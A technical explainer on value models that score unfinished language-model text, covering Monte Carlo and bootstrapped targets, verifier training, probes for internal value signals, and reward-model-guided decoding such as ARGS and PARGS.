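# Predicting the value of unfinished text: token-level and prefix-level scores in language model training and decoding

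## What does it mean to score an unfinished text?

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The text usually receives a score only at the end, when a program checks the final answer of a maths solution against the correct one or a reader rates the whole reply. A value model is a trained network that predicts this score from the unfinished text. Developers use the predictions to choose between possible continuations, abandon attempts that are going badly, and find out which parts of a long answer contributed to its score.

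Most of the terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A *prefix* is the prompt plus everything the model has generated so far. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token at each prefix, as a language model does. The policy includes the sampling settings, so the same network sampled with more randomness is, strictly, a different policy. A *rollout* is one complete continuation sampled from a prefix. The *outcome reward*, R, is a score given only to the finished text, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

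Chang, Cohen and Sung (2023) formulate text generation as a decision problem in *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations*. The prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and taking an action only appends that token to the prefix. Every reward before the last is zero. Unlike a robot or a card player, the policy faces no randomness from its environment, so all the uncertainty about the ending comes from its own later choices.

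### The value of a prefix

The value of a prefix s under a policy π is the average outcome reward when that policy writes the rest:

V(s) = E[R | s, π]

If the reward can only be 0 or 1, the average reduces to a probability:

V(s) = 1 × P(R = 1 | s, π) + 0 × P(R = 0 | s, π) = P(R = 1 | s, π)

Chang and colleagues prove this as a lemma. A value of 0.7 means that, in the long run, seven in ten rollouts from that prefix succeed. With a graded reward, such as a translation score between 0 and 1, the value is an expected score, not a probability. A value of 0.7 could then mean that the finished translation is sure to be fairly good, or that it may turn out either excellent or poor.

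*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) calls this quantity the "prefix success probability", *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) calls it a "Monte-Carlo correctness value", and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) calls it the "potential" of a reasoning step. It differs from the correctness of the latest step, because a model can make a mistake, correct it and still finish with the right answer. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) raises this complication for labels made from rollouts.

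Take a maths question that some model answers correctly half the time, so that the prompt has value 0.5. The model's first step can go two ways, with equal chance. Either it sets up a good equation, after which it succeeds 80% of the time, or it sets up a bad one, after which it still succeeds 20% of the time. The average of the two next values is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

which is the value of the prompt. This is no coincidence of the numbers. Every continuation of the prompt runs through one of the two steps, so the success rate from the prompt has to equal the success rates after each step, weighted by how often the policy takes it. The rule gives a check on any value model that needs no answer key: if it assigns 0.5 to this prompt and 0.8 and 0.7 to the two equally likely next prefixes, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

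The change in value measures what the step contributed. The good equation raised the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3, and the bad one lowered it to 0.2, a loss of 0.3. This change is the step's *advantage*, or how much better the step is than the policy's average choice at that prefix. Advantages depend on how often the policy takes each step, so a good step that it nearly always takes has a small advantage. Suppose the model picked the good equation nine times in ten, with the same success rates afterwards. The prompt's value would then be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the good equation's advantage would be only 0.06 and the bad one's would be −0.54.

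The changes in true value over any rollout, whatever its length, also add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt, so they divide that difference fully among the steps. If the rollout with the good equation ends in a correct answer, the value goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1. The gains are 0.3 and 0.2, and their sum is 0.5, which equals the final reward of 1 minus the prompt's value of 0.5.

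In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) show how far a value can move within one answer. They had a small reasoning model attempt each question in a standard maths set 128 times and picked out the 2,147 questions it got right between 121 and 127 times. For each question, they took one wrong attempt, cut it off at every 10% of its length from 10% to 90%, and sampled new endings from each cut. The success rate tends to fall towards zero as more of the wrong attempt is kept, though not always steadily, and there is often a prefix with a value of about 0.5. Since the question and the model stay the same, the drop from about 0.95 is due to a few paragraphs of misleading reasoning.

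A prefix of a failed attempt can still have value, because its value is the average outcome over all the continuations the model could sample from it, and the failed attempt is only one sample. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), new continuations from the last valid segment of a failed attempt sometimes reached the correct answer.

### The same text in different hands

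By definition, the value of a prefix depends on the policy that completes it as well as on the prefix itself. A half-finished proof therefore has a higher value under a model that can finish it than under one that can't.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives direct evidence that a prefix's value depends on the policy that completes it, and that this value can be respectable even when the policy would hardly ever write the prefix. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A solver program wrote short openings such as "Let me try: 4 *", and the researchers measured how often earlier and later training checkpoints of the same model reached a valid solution along that route. The rate rose from 0.113 to 0.212 in a run with the training algorithm PPO, and from 0.131 to 0.188 in a run with another algorithm,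 GRPO. The openings were the same, so the gain came from the policy. When the late PPO model had to write its own openings, it completed these routes at a rate of only 0.018, because it had almost stopped choosing such openings.

The value of an unfinished text depends on what the model continuing it is allowed to do, as well as on which model it is. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning of stronger models into ten segments and gave growing portions to weaker ones. Some had to answer at once and others could go on reasoning. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, models that had to answer at once rarely succeeded until the text contained the answer. Of their first correct responses, 94.5% came at or after that point. When the models could continue reasoning, 88% came before it. A partial derivation is therefore worth much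 more to a policy that can keep reasoning than to one that must answer immediately. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, however, the weaker models' scores already differed before they saw any of the reasoning, and their ranking stayed roughly the same for much of the way as they were given more of it.

A "stronger" continuer here means one more likely to succeed from the particular prefix being scored, which is not the same as being better at solving problems from scratch. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) took questions that all 15 of its models could solve every time and inserted a stretch of reasoning about some other question. The best model on maths benchmarks, averaging 82.6%, recovered in 33.4% of cases, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, averaging 59.9%, recovered in 98.4%. The inserted text differed between models because each had written its own, but the gap is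 too wide to assume that a higher benchmark score makes every prefix worth more.

A score therefore has a definite meaning only when the policy is stated, and it becomes outdated when the policy changes. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, point out that a conventional value model has one policy built into its weights, so it needs further training after each change. Their model instead takes as input a record of which earlier questions the policy got right and wrong, but it scores the prompt alone, before any response is written.

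### Why the value has to be estimated

In principle, the value of an unfinished text can be computed by multiplying each possible continuation's probability by its reward and adding the results, but there are far too many continuations to list. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2021) gives over 30,000 tokens as a routine vocabulary size for translation systems. With 30,000 choices at each position, a passage of just 100 tokens has about 10^448 possible forms. By comparison, the usual estimate for the board game Go is roughly 10^360 possible games, based on about 250 legal moves at each of 150 turns.

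We can instead estimate the value by drawing N rollouts from the prefix, counting the K that succeed, and taking K/N as the *Monte Carlo value*. The estimate is right on average, but any single one is noisy, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* stresses that repeating the procedure could produce a different count. If the true value is 0.5 and N is 8, the count is exactly four only 27% of the time, and about one time in seven it is six or more, giving an estimate of 0.75 or higher. The typical error is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

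*Beyond the First Error* sampled eight completions at each of nearly a million reasoning steps, which took about 23,000 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. Sampling like this can supply training data, but few researchers have the computing power to do it at every token of every answer. A value model replaces the sampled completions with a single prediction. Its errors come from noise in its training data and from failures to generalise.

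### From Go to translation

This problem first arose in game programs. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go. Its value network took a board position and predicted who would win. As with text, the value of a position is the expected result if a stated policy plays out the rest of the game, here for both sides. The researchers would have preferred the value under perfect play, but nobody can compute that, so they used the value under their strongest policy. One pass through the network was nearly as accurate as averaging 100 games played out by that policy, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

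Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, carried the idea over to text and drew the comparison with AlphaGo themselves. Language systems of the time mostly used beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial sentences and extends them word by word. Probability alone is short-sighted. When the researchers forced a dialogue system to write 20 tokens, beam search had kept sentences meant to be short and padded them out: "come on let 's go let 's go go go". Their remedy was a future-outcome predictor, Q. They took finished texts, labelled every prefix with the score of the whole, and trained a network to predict the label. The system then ranked each candidate token by

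log p(token | prefix) + γ Q(prefix with the token added),

where γ sets the weight of the forecast. Q could predict the remaining length, or BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human reference. The gains were modest. A strong German-to-English system went from 27.9 to 28.3 BLEU, and a weaker one from 18.9 to 19.7.

The training texts could come from the model or from people, and the choice changes what Q means. A predictor that learns from human sentences forecasts how the text would turn out if a person finished it. *Decoding with Value Networks for Neural Machine Translation* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network, also inspired by AlphaGo, that instead predicts the score of a partial translation "if it is completed by the NMT model", meaning the translation system itself. Adding such a network to beam search became known as value-guided beam search.

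In the larger tests by Leblond and colleagues, value guidance scored lower than plain beam search on BLEU from English to German (27.17 against 27.75) and barely higher from English to French (39.33 against 39.24). It clearly helped on a measure that compares the translation with the source sentence and needs no reference, raising the German score from 83.40 to 85.10. An experiment on the value network explains much of the difference. The network's average error in predicting BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.112 from an unfinished translation and 0.111 from a finished one, so seeing the ending hardly helped. When the network was given the human reference instead of the source sentence, its error on unfinished translations fell to 0.065. Its main problem was that it lacked the information to judge even a complete translation. Any prefix score can be wrong about how the text will continue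 or about what counts as good.

Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, that across several tasks beam search was enough when a model's probabilities already tracked quality. Value guidance helped when the goal differed from what the model had learned, as when a general text generator had to avoid toxic language.

### Steering, stopping and training

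Steering is the use these translation systems pioneered: score the candidate continuations and favour the promising ones. What matters is the order of the candidates, and an error that raises all their scores by the same amount does no harm. (Sampling exactly from a reward-weighted version of the model calls for a related quantity, the tilted value, which averages the exponentiated reward.)

A score's exact value matters more when it is used to stop an attempt than when it is used to rank candidates. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) computes a score from the first part of a reasoning text and flags the attempt for termination once the estimated chance of a wrong answer passes a cutoff. At 2,000 words, the rule ended roughly a quarter of attempts. An error that shifts every score equally doesn't change a ranking, but it would make this rule end promising attempts or continue hopeless ones.

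Reinforcement learning uses the differences in value to make steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely. A value model used this way is called a critic. Real answers run to thousands of tokens, and most of them change the value by far less than the 0.3 in the worked example, so the critic has to detect small changes. It must also stay accurate as each round of training changes the policy.

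## How is a model trained to predict the value of a prefix?

Most value models start as copies of the language model whose text they will score. At each position, a language model turns the tokens so far into an internal state, a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that state into a probability for every possible next token. A value head is a small extra output layer that turns the same state into a single number, usually by multiplying each entry by a learned weight and adding up the results. Because each state depends only on the tokens up to its position, one pass over a finished text scores every prefix in it.

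In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used an even smaller head, with only two parameters. They reserved one special token in the vocabulary, multiplied the model's ordinary output for that token by one learned number, and added a second learned number. Nearly all the learning therefore took place in the network beneath the head.

### The basic recipe

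Cobbe and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted a "verifier" that could pick the best of many attempted solutions to a school maths problem. They trained it in four steps:

1. Train a language model, the generator, on human-written solutions. Two passes over the data were enough, and with more training its solutions became too alike.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem. Grade each one 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if not.
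3. Copy the grade to every token of the solution. The tokens of the question get no target.
4. Train the verifier for one pass to predict the grade at each token.

The verifier also kept training on next-token prediction, which improved its judgements. Starting it from the generator's weights worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model.

This method needs known final answers but no human grading of the steps. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, used 7,473 known answers to grade 747,300 solutions. By their count, grading the steps would have taken about 2.6 million annotations, 350 times the number of known answers. However, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still gets a 1, so the model learns the chance that the final answer will match, which is not quite the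 same as the chance that the solution will be sound.

### Why grades for whole texts teach values for prefixes

Copying a solution's grade to each of its tokens can give similar openings different targets. If a solution opens well but ends with an arithmetic slip, every token gets a 0, including those in the sound opening. In solutions that end correctly, the tokens in similar openings get a 1. A network that has to give one number for all these openings does best by predicting the average of their targets.

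To see why, let V be the true value of a prefix s and f the network's prediction for it. Averaged over all the ways the text could end, the squared error is

E[(f − R)² | s] = (f − V)² + Var(R | s),

where Var(R | s) is the variance of the reward across those endings. The prediction has no effect on the variance, so the error is smallest when f = V. With a 0-or-1 reward the variance is V(1 − V). At a prefix with value 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 gives an average squared error of 0.21, a prediction of 0.5 gives 0.25 and a prediction of 1 gives 0.30. Noisy labels slow the learning down, but they leave the best prediction where it was.

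Cross-entropy, the other common loss, is −log f when the text succeeds and −log(1 − f) when it fails. Its average is −V log f − (1 − V) log(1 − f), whose slope is (f − V) / (f(1 − f)), so it is also smallest at f = V. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. If the network predicts 0.01 for a text that succeeds, the cross-entropy is 4.6 and the squared error is 0.98. Cobbe and colleagues tried both losses and found a negligible difference. Absolute error is unsuitable because its average is a straight line in f, so the best prediction is 1 whenever V is above one half and 0 whenever V is below one half. The network would learn to predict the more likely outcome instead of the probability of success.

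Yu and colleagues proved the squared-error result for reasoning steps. Their proof assumes that training can freely set the prediction for each distinct prefix, in which case the best prediction is the share of sampled solutions starting with that prefix that were correct. Most long prefixes occur in only one sampled solution, so this share is 0 or 1, and a network that fitted such data perfectly would only have memorised the outcomes. Networks can still learn useful values because similar prefixes produce similar internal states, so training in effect averages their labels. Stopping after one pass through the data, as both groups did on school maths, limits memorisation.

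For the same reason, a trained value is an average over all the prefixes that the network does not distinguish. If a network recognized only the topic of each problem, its best prediction would be the success rate for that topic. That prediction would be correct on average but would not help in choosing between two attempts at the same problem.

### Copied outcomes, rollouts and bootstrapped targets

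A copied outcome is the same thing as a Monte Carlo value from a single rollout, and a target averaged over K rollouts is less noisy. If the true value is p, the typical error of that average is

√(p(1 − p)/K).

For p = 0.5 this is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.06 with 64.

Sampling rollouts from many prefixes takes a lot of computation. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, point out that sampling from every token generates an amount of text that grows with the square of the solution's length. For a 400-token solution, one rollout from each token comes to about 80,000 tokens, and eight from each come to about 640,000. Developers therefore usually sample rollouts only at the ends of steps. Even then, the same computation could instead generate finished solutions to other problems,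 and more varied data may help a network more than the cleaner labels that rollouts provide.

Bootstrapping, or temporal-difference (TD) learning, reduces the noise without extra sampling. The target for each prefix is the model's own prediction at the next prefix, except for the last prefix, whose target is the actual reward. This works because the value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes that can follow it.

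In the previous section's example, the prompt had value 0.5, and the two equally likely first steps led to values of 0.8 and 0.2. If the predictions after those steps are accurate, the prompt's target is always 0.3 away from its true value, whereas a target copied from the outcome is always 0.5 away. When a solution sets up the good equation but then makes a mistake, the prompt's target is now 0.8 instead of 0.

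The drawback is that errors in later predictions spread to earlier ones. If the prediction after the good equation stayed at 0.6, the prompt's prediction would settle at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, however many solutions the developers sampled. It also takes many updates for the real outcome to affect predictions at the early tokens of a long text. A common compromise, TD(λ), blends later predictions with the final reward. Setting λ to 0 gives the pure next-prediction target, and setting it to 1 gives the copied outcome.

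| Target for a prefix with value 0.5 | Typical error | Extra text to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Copied outcome | 0.50 | None |
| Average of 8 rollouts | 0.18 | 8 continuations per prefix |
| Average of 64 rollouts | 0.06 | 64 continuations per prefix |
| Prediction at the next prefix | 0.30 in the worked example, plus any error in that prediction | None |

Copied outcomes also give every token of a text the same target, which can flatten the predictions within an answer.

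### From verifiers to value models

Cobbe and colleagues compared a verifier that predicted a solution's correctness after every token with one that predicted it only after the last token. They used their dataset GSM8K, which has 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and set aside about 1,000 of them for testing. For each test problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

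The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up better, and it was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier showed signs of overfitting. The researchers guessed that scoring every token pushes the network to judge the reasoning along the way instead of memorising final answers. Much of the benefit seems to have been protection against overfitting, because the solution-level verifier reached a similar level when they trained it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

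A 6-billion-parameter model that used a verifier of the same size to choose among its own samples slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led the researchers to suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates per problem up to about 400, then fell. They thought this was because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier mistakenly scores highly.

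All these tests ranked finished solutions, so they provide little evidence about whether the mid-solution scores were accurate. For those scores, the paper gives only a handful of hand-picked examples. In one, the score drops after the solution gives the money spent as $64 instead of the correct $88.

Yu and colleagues used the mid-solution scores in a value-guided beam search over whole reasoning steps, sampling K candidates at a time and keeping the few with the highest predicted value. For comparison, they also used the same network to rank K finished solutions, which isolates what the partial scores add. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The generator, Llama2-7B, solved 11% of these puzzles unaided. With K = 20, ranking finished solutions raised this to 65.3% and guiding the steps raised it to 78.7%. With K = 100, the figures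 were 95.3% and 98.3%.

On GSM8K, scoring partial solutions improved accuracy less. With the same generator and K = 20, guidance reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for ranking finished solutions. With the stronger Mistral-7B and K = 100, both methods reached 84.7%. These are the best results over several choices of how many partial solutions to keep. When the system kept only one at each step, Llama2-7B's accuracy at K = 20 fell to 55.9%, well below its accuracy with ranking finished solutions. A single mistaken score can then discard every good partial solution.

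The network learned from solutions that the generator wrote without guidance, so it predicts the chance of success under plain sampling. The search prunes weak continuations, which changes the policy. The true chance of success during the search is therefore usually higher than the score, although the scores may still rank prefixes correctly.

Lee and colleagues changed the targets by labeling each token with the share of correct solutions among all the sampled solutions that have the same tokens up to and including that one. This requires no extra sampling. Suppose three solutions share an opening and only one of them is correct. Each token in the opening gets 1/3. When one wrong solution branches off, its remaining tokens get 0, and the tokens that the other two still share get 1/2. After those two diverge, the remaining tokens of the correct solution get 1 and those of the wrong one get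 0.

The token-supervised value model had a lower error than one trained on copied outcomes. The root-mean-square error fell from 0.2813 to 0.2575 with Mistral 7B as generator, and from 0.2471 to 0.2406 with a version of it fine-tuned for maths. In a step-by-step search on 500 problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 39.3% with the fine-tuned Mistral and from 42.4% to 45.0% with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, or about 13 more problems in each case.

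The advantage of shared labels is smoother training, since they hold no information that the copied grades lack. If m solutions share a prefix, their average grade is ȳ, and the model predicts f for that prefix, the squared errors against the copied grades add up to m(f − ȳ)² plus a constant. The squared errors against the shared label add up to m(f − ȳ)², so exactly the same predictions minimise both totals over the whole training set. The shared label reduces the noise in each small batch of training examples because it includes grades from solutions outside the batch.

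The error figures also need care, because they are measured against estimates of the true values, which Lee and colleagues made by applying the same counting method to 256 solutions per test problem. Once a solution's prefix differs from those of the other 255, its "true value" is just its own outcome, 0 or 1. Even a perfect value model would show a sizeable error on this measure, because the variance term in the squared-error formula remains. The comparison between the two models is still valid, but 0.26 is not the typical distance between a prediction and the real value.

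Later developers scaled value models up to much longer texts, in one case training on 2.5 million reasoning traces.

### Does the language model already hold this information?

Cobbe and colleagues got better results by starting the verifier from the generator's weights, which raises the question of whether a language model's internal states already contain information that predicts its own success. Researchers test this with a probe, a small network that they train to predict some quantity from a language model's internal states without changing the model.

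Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a two-layer probe on the states of one layer at a time, using TD targets. They then tested it at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure; random guessing would give 0.5.

Next they looked for the parts of the state that the probe relied on. They ranked the entries of the state by the total size of the probe's weights on them, removed the lowest-ranked, and measured the AUC again. The AUC stayed roughly level even with 99% of the entries removed. They call the remaining entries "value neurons", after brain cells that represent how rewarding something is. "Neuron" is a loose term here, since these entries are positions in a list of numbers that the layers pass along.

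The value neurons' forecasts were modestly accurate, with an average AUC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.52 for the models' own stated confidence. The length of the question alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks, so the probe may partly be picking up signs of a hard question. The comparison also favors the value neurons, because the researchers report their AUC at whichever degree of pruning worked best. A score computed before the answer begins can't separate good from bad attempts at the same question, because all of them share that prefix.

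To test whether the model uses these entries, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them, the value neurons, to zero in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason. Its accuracy on 500 maths problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing a random 1% left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%. In layer 2, they also tested four other kinds of component known to strongly influence language models. The largest drop among these was to 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for the value neurons. Zeroing the value neurons did less harm on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, where accuracy fell from 82.2% to 66.2%.

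These entries clearly matter for solving maths problems, but it is unclear whether that is because they encode value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern that doesn't involve value. Removing the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, and by much less on tasks in other domains. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, a model still wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. The value neurons could likewise be part of how the model reasons, and the probe could be detecting how well that reasoning is working on the question.

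A signal that can be read from a model's internal state also does not always have the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a small model that did worse than chance on a forced-choice task with repeated names. A simple probe could read from the model's internal state whether a name had appeared before. Subtracting more of this signal lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.230, though it should have raised accuracy if the signal caused the errors. A better test of the value neurons would raise or lower their forecast without disabling them, then check whether the model behaves as though its prospects had changed, for instance by dropping an approach sooner.

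Xu and colleagues also looked for entries that track surprise, which they call "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. In an early version of the paper, they picked out 50 entries per layer whose activity rose when the model unexpectedly succeeded and dipped when it unexpectedly failed. In the revised version, they trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of reasoning changes the value, using rollouts to compute the targets, and pruned it in the same way.

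The evaluation includes only paragraphs that change the estimated value by more than 0.3. A filter like this makes sense because the difference between two rollout estimates is noisier than either estimate. With eight rollouts at each end of a paragraph and a true value of 0.5 at both, chance alone produces a typical difference of 0.25. Even with the filter, the correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged only 0.28 across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model.

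That weak signal was still useful for choosing between continuations. At the end of each paragraph, the researchers sampled four continuations and kept the one that the surprise probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, this method solved 72.3% of the maths problems, compared with 66.1% when they picked a continuation at random. The length of the question can't explain the improvement, since all four candidates answer the same question. The result is therefore better evidence that the probe's forecast is specific to the attempt than anything measured before the answer starts.

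The findings carried over to other datasets and related models. In one Qwen model, more than 60% of the value neurons found on either GSM8K or ARC were found on both. Xu and colleagues also compared a base model with two models produced from it by different reinforcement learning runs. By the same measure, the value neurons in each of the two overlapped with the base model's by 28% to 29%, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. The neurons therefore seem to predate the reinforcement learning. A value probe trained on the harder maths problems also worked on GSM8K, with an AUC of 0.69, though question length alone reached 0.66. Part of the overlap could arise because neurons with unusually large activations attract any probe. The researchers list large activations among the possible confounds and call their interventions preliminary.

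Other studies have found related signals. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) reported signs of TD learning inside Llama 3 70B as it worked on reinforcement learning tasks given in its prompt. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a single direction in the internal states of Qwen3-8B that separates text written before the model satisfies a hidden criterion from text written after. The direction had an AUC above 0.95 on 25 criteria not used to find it. This AUC is far higher than the 0.67 for value neurons, but the task is easier because the probe only has to recognise a success that has already happened.

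A probe needs almost no extra computation or memory because it reads a score from internal states that the language model already computes, whereas a separate value model of the same size roughly doubles the memory needed. A probe still has to learn from graded outcomes, and like any value model, it may need retraining when the policy changes.

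## Can a reward model trained on finished text score unfinished text?

Many developers already have a network that scores text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's preferences and then tune a language model to earn higher scores from it. The reward model usually has the same design as a value model, so it can output a score for half a reply. But a standard reward model is trained only on its output at the last token, whereas the verifiers in the previous section had a training target at every token.

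### Learning from comparisons

The training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label showing which one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every reply to a prompt doesn't change it. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a value of 0.7.

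Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used such a model to steer generation without retraining the language model. At each position, the system takes the most probable next tokens, appends each one to the prefix, and ranks them by

log p(token | prefix) + β r(prefix with the token added),

where β sets the strength of the guidance. The future-outcome predictor that Li, Monroe and Jurafsky used in 2017 entered the same kind of formula, but it had learned from prefixes. The reward model in ARGS had seen only finished replies.

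### What the training leaves open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that this training leaves the scores of prefixes arbitrary. The argument takes three steps:

1. The loss contains only the scores of finished replies. A finished reply ends with a special end token, so no unfinished prefix is among them.
2. Take a reward model that minimises the loss, and replace its scores for unfinished prefixes with any numbers at all.
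3. No term of the loss has changed, so the altered model minimises it too.

In their own proof, the score of a text is the sum of its token rewards. If a three-token reply has a score of 6, the token rewards could be 2, 2 and 2, or 0, 0 and 6, or 9, −7 and 4. The two-token prefix would then score 4, 0 or 2, respectively. More comparisons of finished texts don't determine the prefix's score, because they also constrain only totals.

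In their worst case, every unfinished prefix scores 0 and every finished reply gets its proper score. The reward term is then 0 for every token that continues the reply, so guided sampling chooses among those tokens as the original language model would. The reward changes only the relative weight of the token that ends the reply, so it influences when the reply stops but not what it contains. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.1, the finished reply would score 2, and β is 1. The token's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, while the weights of all the other tokens still total 0.9, so its probability becomes 45%.

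The theorem is about what the loss determines, but a real network computes all its scores with the same weights, so some of what it learns about finished replies should carry over to prefixes. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the others to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, and two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's scores matched their choices for 80% of the whole pairs but only 43% to 50% of the cut ones.

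That is about ten pairs per length, but larger tests gave similar results. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, found that ordinary reward models scored the prefix of the better reply higher 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven ordinary reward models of different sizes. They scored the preferred reply higher in 84% to 94% of pairs when given the full replies, and in 48% to 60% when given only the first half. No predictor could reach 100% on half a reply, since the worse reply sometimes starts better, but guessing would give 50%.

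### Letting prefixes inherit the label

The repair proposed by Rashid and colleagues, called PARGS, is to train on prefixes as well. They cut both replies in a pair at the same length and treat the prefix of the preferred reply as the preferred prefix. As with copied outcomes, the label can be wrong for a particular pair, but the errors average out. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network,

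σ(r(p₁) − r(p₂)) = the share of comparisons in which a reply starting with p₁ beats one starting with p₂.

The score now predicts whether the finished reply would be preferred over another reply in the dataset. That prediction is based on how the people or other models that wrote the dataset's replies would finish the text, rather than on how the policy will actually finish it.

There is also a cost in what the decoding produces. RLHF, in its standard form, rewards high scores and penalises departures from the original "reference" model. Its ideal solution gives each reply a probability proportional to

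p_ref(reply) × e^(β r(reply)).

Applied to texts cut off after i tokens, the same formula defines a policy Pᵢ, and there is a different one for each length. Rashid and colleagues prove that PARGS chooses the next token in proportion to

Pᵢ(first i tokens) / Pᵢ₋₁(first i − 1 tokens).

This ratio would be a policy's next-token probability if its numerator and denominator both came from that policy. They come from two different policies, so the finished text does not follow any single RLHF policy. Computing the full-length policy's next-token probabilities requires summing over all possible completions, so methods that aim for exact reward-weighted sampling rely on approximations.

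In summarisation with GPT2-large, PARGS had an average reward of 2.36, as measured by a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.41 for a model fine-tuned with PPO. ARGS always picks the top-ranked token, while PARGS samples. When PARGS also picked the top-ranked token, it still scored 2.06, so most of its gain over ARGS came from its own reward model. In dialogue with Llama 2 7B, the gap between PARGS and ARGS was only 0.09, with standard errors of about 0.19.

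Xie and colleagues question the inherited labels. They had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge pairs of prefixes as a stand-in for people. These judgements matched the inherited label less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50 tokens. Ordinary reward models matched the same judgements more than 65% of the time at every length. So an ordinary reward model may be better at judging how good a prefix looks so far than at predicting how the reply will turn out, which is what the inherited label reflects.

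They therefore drop the prefix pairs on which a strong reward model disagrees with the inherited label, and give more weight to the pairs on which it is confident. This raised GPT-4's ratings by 3.6% to 10.3% across dialogue, summarisation and reasoning. Their stated ideal is that the opening of a better reply should score at least as high as the opening of a worse one at every length, which is too strict. Suppose reply A beats B and B beats C, while A and C begin with the same words. A's opening must score at least as high as B's, and B's at least as high as C's. Because A and C share an opening, it has to tie with B's, even if one of the two is more likely to lead to a good reply.

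### Scoring a prefix by its best completion

A year later, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticised their own repair, PARGS, with a similar example in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Three replies share an opening p, and each is compared with the same reply, which begins with p′. One of the three is the best possible reply and wins, but the other two lose. Because replies starting with p win only one comparison in three, PARGS scores p lower than p′ by log 2, or about 0.69, even though only p can lead to the best reply.

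Scoring by average reward can do the same. Suppose the language model is equally likely to finish p with a reply worth 6 or one worth −6, and always finishes p′ with a reply worth 4. The value of p is 0 and the value of p′ is 4, so the average also favours p′.

Their method, FaRMA, scores a prefix by the best reply that can follow it. Nobody can search all the completions, so the training enforces a local rule:

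V(prefix) = the highest V(prefix with one more token) over the whole vocabulary.

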